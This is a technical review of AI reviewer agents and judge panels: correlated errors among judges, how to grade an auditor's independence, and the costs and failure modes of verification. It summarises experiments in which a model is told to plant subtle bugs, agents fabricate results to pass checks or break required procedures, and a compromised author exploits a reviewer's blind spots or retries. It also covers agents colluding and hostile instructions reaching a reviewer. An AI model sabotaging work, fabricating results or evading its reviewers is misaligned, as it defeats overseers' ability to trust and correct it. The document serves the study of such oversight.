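A panel of several judges should help if their errors are unrelated, because a majority will outvote one judge's mistake. Correlation weakens this effect. If each of n judges errs with probability p and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is p(1−p)/n × [1 + (n−1)ρ]. Comparing this with the variance for independent judges gives the effective number of judges:

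n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the judges' errors is 0, nine judges count as nine independent ones. If they count as only two, then 1 + 8ρ = 9/2, so ρ is about 0.44. Adding more judges with the same correlation raises the effective number toward a limit of 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

The two-vote result comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language inference tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, much as a grounded reviewer compares a claim with a source. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

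Kohli estimated how independent judges would perform by simulating panels in which each model kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently of the others. The table gives all accuracies as percentages.

| Test | Average correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
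| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On the three inference tests, the panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than the simulation. The best single judge beat the panel on every test except MNLI, where the panel led by 0.2 points.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

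Polling one model repeatedly is even worse. Yang and colleagues compared judges of different sizes and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3 percent with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

Some of the shared error Kohli counts may be a difference of convention. The models called too many statements contradictions, and this accounted for about half of the labels they gave when all nine were wrong. They may have judged the statements more strictly than the people who labelled them. This makes no difference to a pipeline whose users share the labellers' standard, because the panel would still agree on answers that are wrong by that standard. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another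 shared error. Model judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated strongly with its length (0.87), while people's ratings did so much less (0.44). Adding more models to a panel evens out their individual quirks but doesn't remove a bias they share.

### Hard items or shared blind spots

Unrelated reviewers would also miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to see. Kohli's human labels suggest how large this effect is. Ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for each item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations on the same tests were 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison favours people, because their majority defined the right answer, but difficulty for people seems to account for only part of what the models share. Kohli reached a similar conclusion after adjusting for how much the labellers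 disagreed on each item, which left at least 66 percent of the shortfall unexplained.

An item can be easy for people and hard for models, however, and then the cause of the shared errors matters for what a developer should do about them. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the cause is shared components. They borrow their model from reliability engineering, where common-cause failure means that one event disables several safeguards at once, as when two pumps depend on the same power supply. In the model, a fault defeats every reviewer that shares a component with the author with probability γ (gamma). Otherwise, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability q. The chance that it escapes k reviewers is:

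P(all k miss) = γ + (1−γ)·q^k

Adding reviewers shrinks the last term but does not change γ. With a miss rate of 10 percent and the correlation of 0.44 taken from Kohli's result, γ is 4.6 percent, and no number of similar reviewers can get below it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, with the objection that a different model fits the same two numbers. In that model, each fault has its own difficulty, reviewers miss the harder ones more often, and there are no shared components. The table shows the percentage of faults that every reviewer misses under each model.

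| Number of reviewers | Shared components | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 4.65 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 4.64 | 0.94 |

Data on pairs of reviewers can't show whether shared errors come from shared components or from difficulty, but the remedy depends on which it is. If the cause is shared components, a developer should replace the reviewer with a different kind. If it is difficulty, more reviewers of the same kind will eventually catch nearly everything.

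Kohli's counts for all nine judges on MNLI allow a rough comparison of the two models. The shared-component model, fitted to the judges' average error rate of 32.5 percent and correlation of 0.39, predicts that all nine will be wrong on about 16 percent of items and all nine right on 12 percent. The difficulty model predicts 5 and 29 percent, which is close to the 5.1 and 29.0 percent that Kohli observed.

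There was no large block of items that every model was certain to get wrong, so the fixed floor is probably too pessimistic, at least for this task. Similar training could still be why the models share errors, since "difficulty" here means only that models in general tend to miss an item.

### Getting more out of a panel

If few faults get past every reviewer, a panel can catch more of them by approving only when all its members agree. On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was wrong 28.0 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, which is a large improvement but still far worse than the 0.02 percent expected from independent judges. They agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items, so requiring unanimity would leave the other 681 undecided.

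Panels also look better when compared with an average judge than with the best one. The nine models averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI, and their majority vote scored 4.5 points higher. A developer without correct labels can't identify the best judge, and may reasonably prefer a panel to a guess. Kohli offers the comparison with an average judge to explain why a well-known earlier study, which tested panels of small and varied models on six datasets, found that panels helped. Varied knowledge helps most when it matches the task, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where reporting models from different fields stopped most harmful requests.

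A better way of combining the votes can also recover some of the loss. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, ICML 2026 poster) uses the pattern of agreement between judges as evidence. Suppose two of three judges tend to agree with each other about harmless texts and disagree about toxic ones. If those two vote "toxic" and the third votes "harmless", a majority vote gives "toxic". But the agreement between the two suggests that the text is harmless, and this can outweigh their votes.

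With ten judges, this method was 91.2 percent accurate on judging search results, compared with 82.0 percent for a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. On toxicity, the figures were 79.2 and 69.4 percent. On summaries, a simpler version did best, with 80.6 percent against 73.7. The effective number of judges describes how much their average varies, but a pattern of votes can hold information that the average loses. Kohli therefore went too far in concluding that no weighting scheme could get much more out of correlated judges, after the stable methods tested closed at most 11 percent of the gap. But the method has to learn the pattern from many items judged by the same panel, so it suits a pipeline that handles thousands of similar cases better than one that reviews a few unusual reports.

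### Grading a reviewer's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of money and management, and that this is too simple when the auditor is an AI system. They instead grade independence from 0 to 3 on three questions.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review their own work | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access rights |
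| Which components do auditor and agent share? | The same model family, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | No component that learned from data, and a separate route to the records |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | The agent, since the evidence is its own account | Nobody undetected, because secure hardware vouches for how the records arose |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In the sales pipeline, the company runs both agents and the reviewer reads only the author's sentence. Switching the reviewer to another company's model would raise the components grade, but the reviewer's only evidence would still be the author's account, so the overall grade would stay at 0.

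Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how well the scheme would work. In their example, an agent checks a company's purchases, and an internal audit team reviews that agent with a second one from the same model family, using the model provider's logs. Of the faults that the first agent misses and that leave a trace in those logs, such as duplicate invoices, the audit finds and reports 5.9 percent. This figure comes entirely from assumptions: each agent misses 10 percent of faults, 90 percent of the second agent's misses have a shared cause, and the team reports 60 percent of what it finds. The second agent then catches 9.9 percent of the faults that the first missed, and 60 percent of that is 5.9. With other plausible values for the last two assumptions, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

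The same audit finds none of the faults in two other groups: operators rewriting the log, and the two agents secretly cooperating. It would find none whatever percentages were assumed, because in the model such faults show up only in records that reveal tampering. The correlation of 0.44 has better support, since it comes from Kohli's measurements, but Kohli's judges were labelling sentences and comparing answers, and it is unknown whether auditors' misses are equally correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that their calculations describe the model and are not evidence about any real agent.

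They also report some odd results from the scheme. An in-house team with a different model and secure records gets a lower grade than an audit that scores 2 on every question, yet in their model the team finds more faults in the worst case (51.6 percent against 45.8 percent). Their model also doesn't account for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would do very well.

For the top grade on shared components, the auditor needs models from several companies and an ordinary program that redoes the most important checks. The program is required because it shares no training with the agent, but it can still repeat a mistake made by the person who set up the agent. If the person who set up a sales agent also writes the checking program, and wrongly believes that the third quarter ends in September, the program will add up the wrong three months and confirm the agent's figure.

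## Reviewers that can check the work themselves

If the checking program had added up the right months, it would have caught the sales agent's error. Review can also stop a compromised agent, as long as the reviewer has something reliable to check the work against. If the work is short enough to judge by reading, the reviewer may need only a clear specification and the complete work. Otherwise the reviewer has to run tests, repeat the calculation or retrieve the source, as the grounded reviewer did in the file-search tests.

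Much of the evidence comes from programming, where work is unusually easy to test.

### A saboteur in a coding team

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, built a coding pipeline modelled on MetaGPT. One language model played every role, from product manager to engineer. The roles worked in a fixed order, and each read everything the earlier ones had written. The tasks were the 164 problems of HumanEval, which are short Python exercises, each with tests that a solution must pass. In half of the runs, the researchers instructed the engineer to insert subtle bugs, and the other roles didn't know.

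The pipeline's quality-assurance (QA) engineer read the code but never ran it. In one version of the pipeline, it wrote a report that nobody acted on. In the other, it also had to state whether it had found any issues. If it had, a "fixer" read the report and rewrote the code, and nobody reviewed the result. If it hadn't, the code became the final output unchanged.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

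| Model | Honest engineer, no correction | Saboteur, no correction | Honest engineer, review and repair | Saboteur, review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.80 | 54.88 | 62.80 | 59.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.15 | 56.71 | 83.54 | 78.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.15 | 60.37 | 83.54 | 81.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.15 | 81.71 | 84.76 | 84.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.46 | 70.73 | 92.68 | 92.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.56 | 43.90 | 97.56 | 96.95 |

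Without correction, the larger models generally did far more damage than the small ones because they were better at following the instruction to sabotage. With Qwen 3.5 27B, sabotage caused failures on 88 problems that the honest engineer had solved, but on only one when review and repair were added. Sabotage lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 23.8 percentage points without correction and by 2.4 points with correction. These runs used simplified role prompts, but MetaGPT's original prompts gave a similar result. With those prompts, sabotage lowered Qwen 3.5 27B's score from 97.56 to 58.54 percent without correction, while its score with correction was 97.56 percent.

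McAllister and colleagues conclude that the corrected pipelines performed as well under sabotage as with an honest engineer, because none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. That is convincing for Qwen. For Gemma, 164 problems are too few to rule out a modest loss, and the 12B model still lost 4.9 points. Across the five sizes of Gemma they tested, sabotage broke 25 solutions despite the correction stage and accidentally fixed 5, so some loss probably remains. However, the five models worked on the same problems, so these 30 cases aren't independent.

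### Why a reviewer from the same model worked

Here the reviewer caught nearly all of the faults, although reviewers built on the same model as the engineer tend to miss the same faults. This is probably because the engineer could usually have written the correct code but was told not to. The reviewer had the same knowledge without that instruction, so it could recognise the bug.

The published pass rates support this explanation. With an honest engineer, the four models of 9 billion parameters or more failed 70 times in total, both with and without review and repair. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B solved two more problems and each of the two Gemma models solved one fewer. For the same four models, sabotage broke 212 solutions without correction and only 19 with it. The correction stage therefore removed most of the deliberate bugs but made no net difference to the models' own mistakes. A developer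 who tests a same-model reviewer only on planted bugs would greatly overestimate how well it handles ordinary errors.

The task was also well suited to review by reading the code. One problem, for example, asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The saboteur's code sorted the list and compared neighbouring numbers, but stopped one pair too early. The reviewer exposed the bug with the numbers 1.0, 5.0 and 5.1 and a threshold of 0.2, for which the code never compares the last two numbers. The function was only a few lines long, and the problem stated exactly what it should do.

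The reviewer could also check the engineer's code against a plan that the engineer hadn't written, because the product manager, architect and project manager were all honest and their notes gave the correct number of comparisons. A corrupted architect could have spoiled that plan before the engineer or the reviewer saw it.

### The bugs that survived

McAllister and colleagues examined the 19 cases in which sabotage got past the correction stage of a larger model. In 7 of them, all with Gemma models, the reviewer approved the faulty code. One such function was supposed to return the smallest even number in a list and the first position where it occurs, but it returned the last position instead. The reviewer traced the code without running it, using a list where that number appeared more than once, and reported an invented output that matched the expected one. Running the function on that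 list would have exposed the error.

In 11 cases, the reviewer raised an issue but the fixer's code still failed. One reviewer correctly explained that the code divided by each prime factor only once, so it mishandled numbers such as 8. The fixer added an unrelated shortcut and left the fault in place. In the last case, the reviewer found the bug, but its advice happened to contain the phrase that meant "no issues". The gate searched the report for that phrase, so it released the faulty code.

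In most of the surviving cases, the reviewer had objected and the pipeline released bad code anyway. Running the tests again after the repair, or holding back code that still failed, would have prevented these releases. A separate repair stage is useful, but it is another author agent and needs checking like any other.

The experiment has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. HumanEval functions are short, while a bug in a large program may depend on code in several files. The problems have also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen solutions during training, which would help a reviewer recognise a wrong one. The saboteur followed fixed instructions and couldn't adapt to the reviewer's reports. Only the engineer was corrupt, and no model had more than 27 billion parameters. Sabotage and repair both improved with size in this range, but the results don't show which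 will improve faster in much larger models.

### Inspectors and challengers

McAllister and colleagues were responding to *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, which found that chains of agents are especially fragile. In that earlier paper, Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested six multi-agent systems on coding, trick arithmetic questions, translation and grading answers. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its role description or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7 percent in linear systems, where work passes one way down a chain. It fell by 10.5 percent in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5 percent in hierarchical ones, where an agent at the top decides.

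Huang and colleagues think hierarchical systems are strong because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same problem and can compare a faulty answer with sound ones. The ranking is better supported than the exact figures. Only two systems represented each structure, and the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical ones, 12.1 and 9.2 percent depending on how the researchers introduced the errors. One linear and one flat system handled only coding, the task that suffered most from faulty agents, which may have made those structures look worse.

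The researchers then added two kinds of review to the weaker structures. The "Challenger" adds an instruction to every agent's role description that lets it question the results it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads each message between the others and corrects the errors it finds. The table shows coding scores out of 100 for a chain made up of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

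| Condition of the coder | No added review | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role description | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into its messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's best-known result, a recovery of 96.4 percent, comes from the middle row:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 0.964

This is the share of the lost score that the system regained, not the share of errors that the reviewers caught. It is also the best case, though recovery in the bottom row is 93 percent. Since the system remained a chain throughout, the table supports McAllister and colleagues' argument that chains are fragile mainly when no stage can correct mistakes.

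An Inspector has more power than an ordinary reviewer agent because it rewrites messages instead of approving or rejecting them. If it introduces an error into a correct message, the next agent receives no sign that the message was changed. Such errors seem to have done little harm in this test, since the Inspector barely changed the score when the coder was sound.

Reviewers have a harder job when the agent that sets the task is corrupt. In MetaGPT, a faulty product manager reduced the coding score to 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty engineer, and a second system showed a similar pattern. Each gap is only about seven or eight problems, which is weak evidence, but the direction makes sense because a reviewer has no grounds to object to code that faithfully follows a corrupted specification unless it can also see the original request.

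Subtle faults were also more dangerous than crude ones. In three of the systems, the coding score rose when Huang and colleagues increased the share of faulty lines in a message from 40 to 60 percent. The errors had become so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. In some cases, an agent removing an inserted error also fixed one that was already in its code.

### A committee that reads the whole history

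A reviewer that sees only the finished code can't tell how the author produced it. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, the committee that checks simulations has two members and reads the whole history. A single vote of Malicious fails the work. A single Reject sends it back for revision, as do votes of Concern from more than half of the members, which here means both.

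"Malicious" here refers only to an agent that recognises it has failed and makes up results to get past the automatic checks. It doesn't cover an agent that honestly used a corrupted file, and the corruption might not be visible in the history.

The committee helped most with mistakes that caused no error message. In one task, the agent had to write a script to calculate how well a material conducts heat. It often left out a required option, and the script ran without an error but gave a wrong result. Adding the committee raised the share of correct scripts from 72 to 95 percent, because the critics noticed that the script didn't match the manual page. The simulation program's syntax check couldn't have caught the omission, since the scripts had already passed it.

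On a longer task, calculating how fast lithium ions move through a battery fluid, the committee reduced wrong but believable answers (those within a factor of two of the correct one) from 17.8 to 7.5 percent of the runs that reached the final step. Of 30 full simulation runs with the committee, 4 still gave the user an error they had no way of noticing. A single agent with the same tools and no committee did so in 12 of 30 runs, but the two systems also differed in several other ways.

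These figures concern honest agents making ordinary mistakes, and they combine the effect of the review with the effect of the revision. They don't measure how well the committee recognises fabrication. The developers evaluate the committee separately in a supplementary note.

Reading the full history also exposes the reviewer to whatever misled the author. If a document contained a hostile instruction, the reviewer's prompt now contains it too. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the verifier to treat everything in the record as untrusted evidence, even text labelled as a system message or a user request, and to follow none of it. To pass, the agent must have completed the original request and must not have taken any unauthorised action prompted by something it read. The second condition matters because a compromised agent can do what the user asked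 and also do something the user didn't ask for. But the rule against following text in the record is itself only an instruction to a language model, and such warnings don't always work.

### Inspecting the result

An agent's record shows what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what happened. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, compared two ways of checking task completion against human judgments on 120 tasks. A language-model judge that searched the agent's reasoning and actions for evidence on each criterion agreed with the human annotators on 95 tasks. A program that inspected the state of the application afterwards agreed with them on 113.

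Many of the mistakes were barely visible on the screen. An agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones, or format the wrong selection. A program that reads the cells can't overlook this, while a judge has to infer it from partial evidence. The gap between the program and the judge was smaller for individual checklist items, where the program agreed with people 97.3 percent of the time and the judge 92.2 percent. A task usually involves several items, so a judge that is fairly reliable on each can still often be wrong about the whole task.

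Programs make different mistakes, because they apply their rules without regard to context. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to create a routine. The database looked the same before and after, so a program that expected a change would have reported a failure, even though the agent's record showed that the task was complete. In another case, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Every later tool call reported success, so a judge reading only the record could have approved the work, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed.

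The developers address this by having a program extract the facts from the database and a language model interpret them alongside the agent's record. Their examples show that each method can make up for the other's weaknesses, but a few selected cases can't show how often this happens.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of Agent-as-a-Judge, in which the judge inspects the files and other intermediate products of the work. On 55 software development tasks, it did better than an ordinary LLM-as-a-judge and was as reliable as the human baseline. The paper also argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the agent being judged didn't use, since two agents that rely on the same outdated source will agree on the same error.

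Outside a test environment, a reviewer agent may not have the access it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that benchmarks often check results with privileges that a deployed system lacks. A company may not want to let a reviewer agent read its whole customer database, or may use an outside service whose records it can't inspect. A high score from a benchmark's checking program therefore doesn't show that a business could run the same check.

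### What a passing test leaves unchecked

Huang and colleagues studied a coding chain that used a compiler, which reports code that breaks the rules of the language, and errors of that kind did the chain almost no harm. In most of the systems they studied, errors in code that ran but did the wrong thing were more damaging, because a compiler would not report them and they looked like normal code to the other agents.

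Tests of the final result can also miss misconduct along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined what it calls "corrupt success", where simulated customer-service agents reach the right result but break the required procedure. The table shows the share of tasks counted as successful when only the result had to be right, and when the procedure did too.

| Model | Retail, result only | Retail, result and procedure | Airline, result only | Airline, result and procedure |
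|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Testing only the final result would have ranked Mistral above Kimi-K2 in retail, although Mistral followed the procedure far less often. Comparing the agent's actions with a list of expected ones reveals some violations, such as an action the task didn't call for. Others, such as telling a customer about a policy that doesn't exist, require a judgement about meaning, so the researchers used a language model to assess those. When they checked 150 of its assessments by hand, 89.3 percent were correct, so the stricter success rates are estimates too.

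Someone has to decide which requirements a program can check and which need judgement, and language models seem to be poor at this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested them on 73 rules from a credit agent in commercial use. Every model tended to overstate how much a verifier could check, though the size of the error is uncertain because the estimates rest on only 24 rules that needed true judgement. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second one would help little. The paper recommends settling the question in advance by trying to run the checks, instead of asking a model each time.

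It also matters who wrote the tests. An author agent that misunderstands a task may write tests that contain the same misunderstanding, and a compromised one can avoid testing the part it has corrupted. A reviewer that runs those tests gains evidence that the code passes them, but it hasn't independently verified the work. In the sales pipeline, if the author's script read the superseded tab, a reviewer that reran the script would get $4.2 million again.

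### What the checking costs

Repeated checks and corrections can use a large part of a system's budget. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a financial analysis system sold by their company, Isotopes AI. Separate critics review its code, charts and final output, and any of them can send work back. Of 522 customer sessions, 392 needed at least one retry. In those sessions, retries used 38.6 percent of the credits charged to customers and 21.8 percent of the processing time.

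Just 109 sessions, those that needed six or more extra rounds, used 68 percent of the credits spent on further attempts. The total leaves out the credits spent reviewing first attempts, so it understates the cost of review. It also leaves out the 130 sessions that passed the first time, so further attempts would make up less than 38.6 percent of the whole budget.

The benefit to customers is harder to establish. They rejected the result in 7.9 percent of sessions, and the company counts all the others as successes, including any in which the customer accepted a wrong figure without noticing. The company also didn't measure how often the reviewer rejected correct work, so some of the extra cost may have come from redoing it.

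Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also multiply the share of errors that got past each layer of critics, on the assumption that the layers fail independently, and find that the result matches the 7.9 percent they observed. This doesn't support the assumption. They measured each layer only on the sessions that the previous one had failed to settle, so the product has to match the observed share apart from rounding:

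392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522 = 7.9 percent

In a smaller test with a known answer, the task was to compare nine invoices with an expense report and find a $40 discrepancy. The system with critics found it in 18 of 20 trials and took 4.2 minutes on average, while a single model found it in 6 of 10 and took one to two minutes. With so few trials, chance could explain part of the difference. When the researchers asked the single model to verify its work after it had found the right answer, it changed to a wrong one in 3 of 5 trials. Asking a model to recheck its work without new evidence can make the result worse.

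Some checks are simple enough to do without a language model. In a similar invoice task, the code critic found that the program for reading the documents had left invoice numbers, dates and totals blank, and correcting this took several rounds. A few lines of ordinary code could have found the empty fields. The critic could then have focused on questions that need judgement, such as whether two differently spelled vendor names refer to the same company.

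## From verdict to decision: base rates, retries and error handling

How far anyone can trust an approved output depends on the reviewer agent's error rates, how often the author agent is wrong, and what the pipeline does after a rejection or when no verdict arrives.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose an author agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. The reviewer has a false approval rate of 30 percent and a false rejection rate of 5 percent. On average, the outputs divide like this:

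| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Bad | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 917.5 | 82.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 917.5 approved outputs, 15 are bad, or 1.6 percent, compared with 5 percent before review. A fairly lenient reviewer has cut the risk of a bad output by about two thirds. It has also rejected more good outputs than bad ones, because it reviewed far more good ones.

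The general formula, where b is the share of outputs that are bad, f the false approval rate and r the false rejection rate, is:

share of approved outputs that are bad = b·f / (b·f + (1 − b)(1 − r))

If 40 percent of the outputs were bad instead of 5 percent, 17 percent of the same reviewer's approvals would be wrong. A developer therefore can't assume the 1.6 percent figure holds for a harder task, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

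Those rates may also change. On three sets of programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that verifiers wrongly accept a larger share of bad solutions when a more capable model wrote them. Such a model makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to get through.

The calculation does not hold for a compromised author. The 30 percent is an average over many kinds of fault, some of which the reviewer nearly always catches and others it nearly always misses. An honest author's mistakes are spread over these kinds more or less by accident. A compromised author may produce only the kinds that the reviewer misses, so all 50 bad outputs pass. The approved outputs then include 50 bad ones in 952.5, or 5.2 percent, which is slightly worse than having no reviewer, because the reviewer also rejects some good work. A compromised author can also decide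 how many of its outputs are bad, so it has some control over both b and f.

### When the author may try again

Many pipelines return rejected work to the author for another attempt. If a bad output passes 30 percent of the time and each verdict is independent of the others, the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

The reviewer's false approval rate for a persistent author has more than doubled, although nothing about the reviewer has changed.

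Verdicts on the same text aren't fully independent. If the reviewer always gave the same output the same verdict, resubmitting it would achieve nothing and the figure would stay at 30 percent. Iyengar models the range between independent and identical verdicts by giving each output its own chance of approval. Some wrong answers have a very high chance. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. But an author agent that rewrites its work between attempts gets a fresh verdict each time, and a persistent bad author can also learn from reviewer comments meant to help an honest one improve.

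Retries can weaken a review even when the author is honest. Suppose the 50 bad outputs come from 50 tasks that the author always gets wrong, while it always gets the other 950 right. With three attempts per task and independent verdicts, the reviewer approves nearly all the good outputs but also about 33 of the bad ones, so 3.3 percent of approved outputs are bad. With unlimited attempts, every output eventually passes, so the share returns to 5 percent and the review only adds delay. If the author instead has a 5 percent chance of failing on every task, each new attempt has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the share stays at 1.6 percent.

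Real tasks seem to lie between these cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models retries with an imperfect verifier by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. Iyengar shows how much this division can matter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27 percent on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them at least once. The success rates measured for individual problems imply only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

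On hard tasks, the reviewer's errors set a ceiling that more attempts can't raise. If the author solves a task with probability p, the share of its approved answers that are correct is:

(1 − r)·p / ((1 − r)·p + f·(1 − p))

When the author gets a task right one time in ten, 26 percent of the example reviewer's approvals are correct, however many times the author retries. This is a good reason to limit the number of rejections and have the system decline to answer once it reaches the limit, as Afoud and Wu propose.

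### Regeneration with several checkers

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 workshop paper, reach a much more hopeful conclusion about retries. In their method, n copies of a checker model vote on each output, and the output passes if at least k of them approve. Otherwise the author generates a new one from scratch, without seeing any comments. An output that a single checker approves with probability a passes the vote with probability:

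P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) · aⁱ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Voting widens the gap between the approval rates of good and bad outputs. In one of the paper's tests, a single checker approved 73 percent of good answers and 21 percent of bad ones. If four of six checkers must approve, the formula gives 80 percent for good answers and only 2 percent for bad ones. As the number of checkers grows, with a suitable approval threshold, the share of bad outputs among those that pass falls exponentially, while the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of checkers. The paper's more cautious estimate is that each tenfold reduction in failures costs an additional 10 times the price of an unchecked answer in one test, and 13 times in the other, approximately.

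The researchers then ran both tests until 1,000 outputs had passed. In the first, GPT-4o-mini had to stick to its answer to a mathematics problem while a user insisted on a wrong one. Without checking, it gave a wrong answer 62 percent of the time. With checking, 15.6 percent of the answers that passed were still wrong, and the cost was 6.6 times as high. In the second, an older model had to keep a password secret from a customer trying to trick it. It had failed in 11 of 50 unchecked replies, and 3.2 percent of the replies that passed still gave something away.

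The method can probably do better than these results, because the tests appear to have used a looser approval threshold than the paper states. The stated threshold is four of six checkers, but with that threshold the paper's formula predicts under 4 percent wrong answers on the mathematics test, while the paper reports a prediction of 15.5 percent. A threshold of three gives about 15 percent and also fits the number of answers the checkers rejected.

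The more serious limit is that the exponential fall assumes the output checkers approve most often is a good one. If some wrong answer is more convincing than every right answer, a stricter vote selects for it. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this assumption holds when the number of possible outputs is huge. Their estimate that about 109 times the basic cost would reduce failures to one in a trillion rests on 100 sampled answers to one problem. A very convincing wrong answer that turns up once in 1,000 attempts would probably be missing from that sample, but would cause most of the failures at strict thresholds. A compromised author breaks the assumptions more directly, because it doesn't draw its outputs at random.

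Asking for more verdicts can even make approvals less reliable. Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example gets three verdicts and the majority decides. If every bad output has a 30 percent chance of approval per verdict, the share of bad outputs among those approved falls from 1.6 to 1.1 percent. But if a third of the bad outputs pass 90 percent of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 30 percent and the share rises slightly, to 1.7 percent. Iyengar shows that a majority vote does harm in the long run exactly when it multiplies false approvals by more than it multiplies correct ones. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

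### When no verdict arrives

A reviewer agent can time out, hit a usage limit or return text that the gate can't read. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused 57 percent of failures on mathematics problems and 53 percent on a general knowledge test in one multi-agent system, which ran on a small model that is now old.

The gate needs a rule for missing verdicts. It can fail open and treat them as approvals, as the program in Tanveer's pilot did with reviews it couldn't read, or fail closed and treat them as rejections. If the reviewer in the example returned nothing for 10 percent of outputs, failing open would raise the share of bad outputs among those approved from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. Failing closed would leave that share unchanged but block 100 unreviewed outputs, 95 of them good.

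Failing closed is the safer choice, but it can hide a broken reviewer. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe a case from their own system, which searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each attempt presented as complete, and all three had to approve it. The program recorded any error or unreadable response as "not approved", the same as a rejection.

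Over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, 12 attempted proofs reached the reviewers and none passed. In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude reviewer produced no judgement. Eight times the program couldn't find a readable response, and twice the request to the model failed. Since approval had to be unanimous, those ten proofs would have failed even if they had been perfect. The runs finished normally, so the operators got no warning that the reviewer was failing. They found out from detailed logs of every model call. They suspect a problem with reading Claude's long responses but haven't confirmed it.

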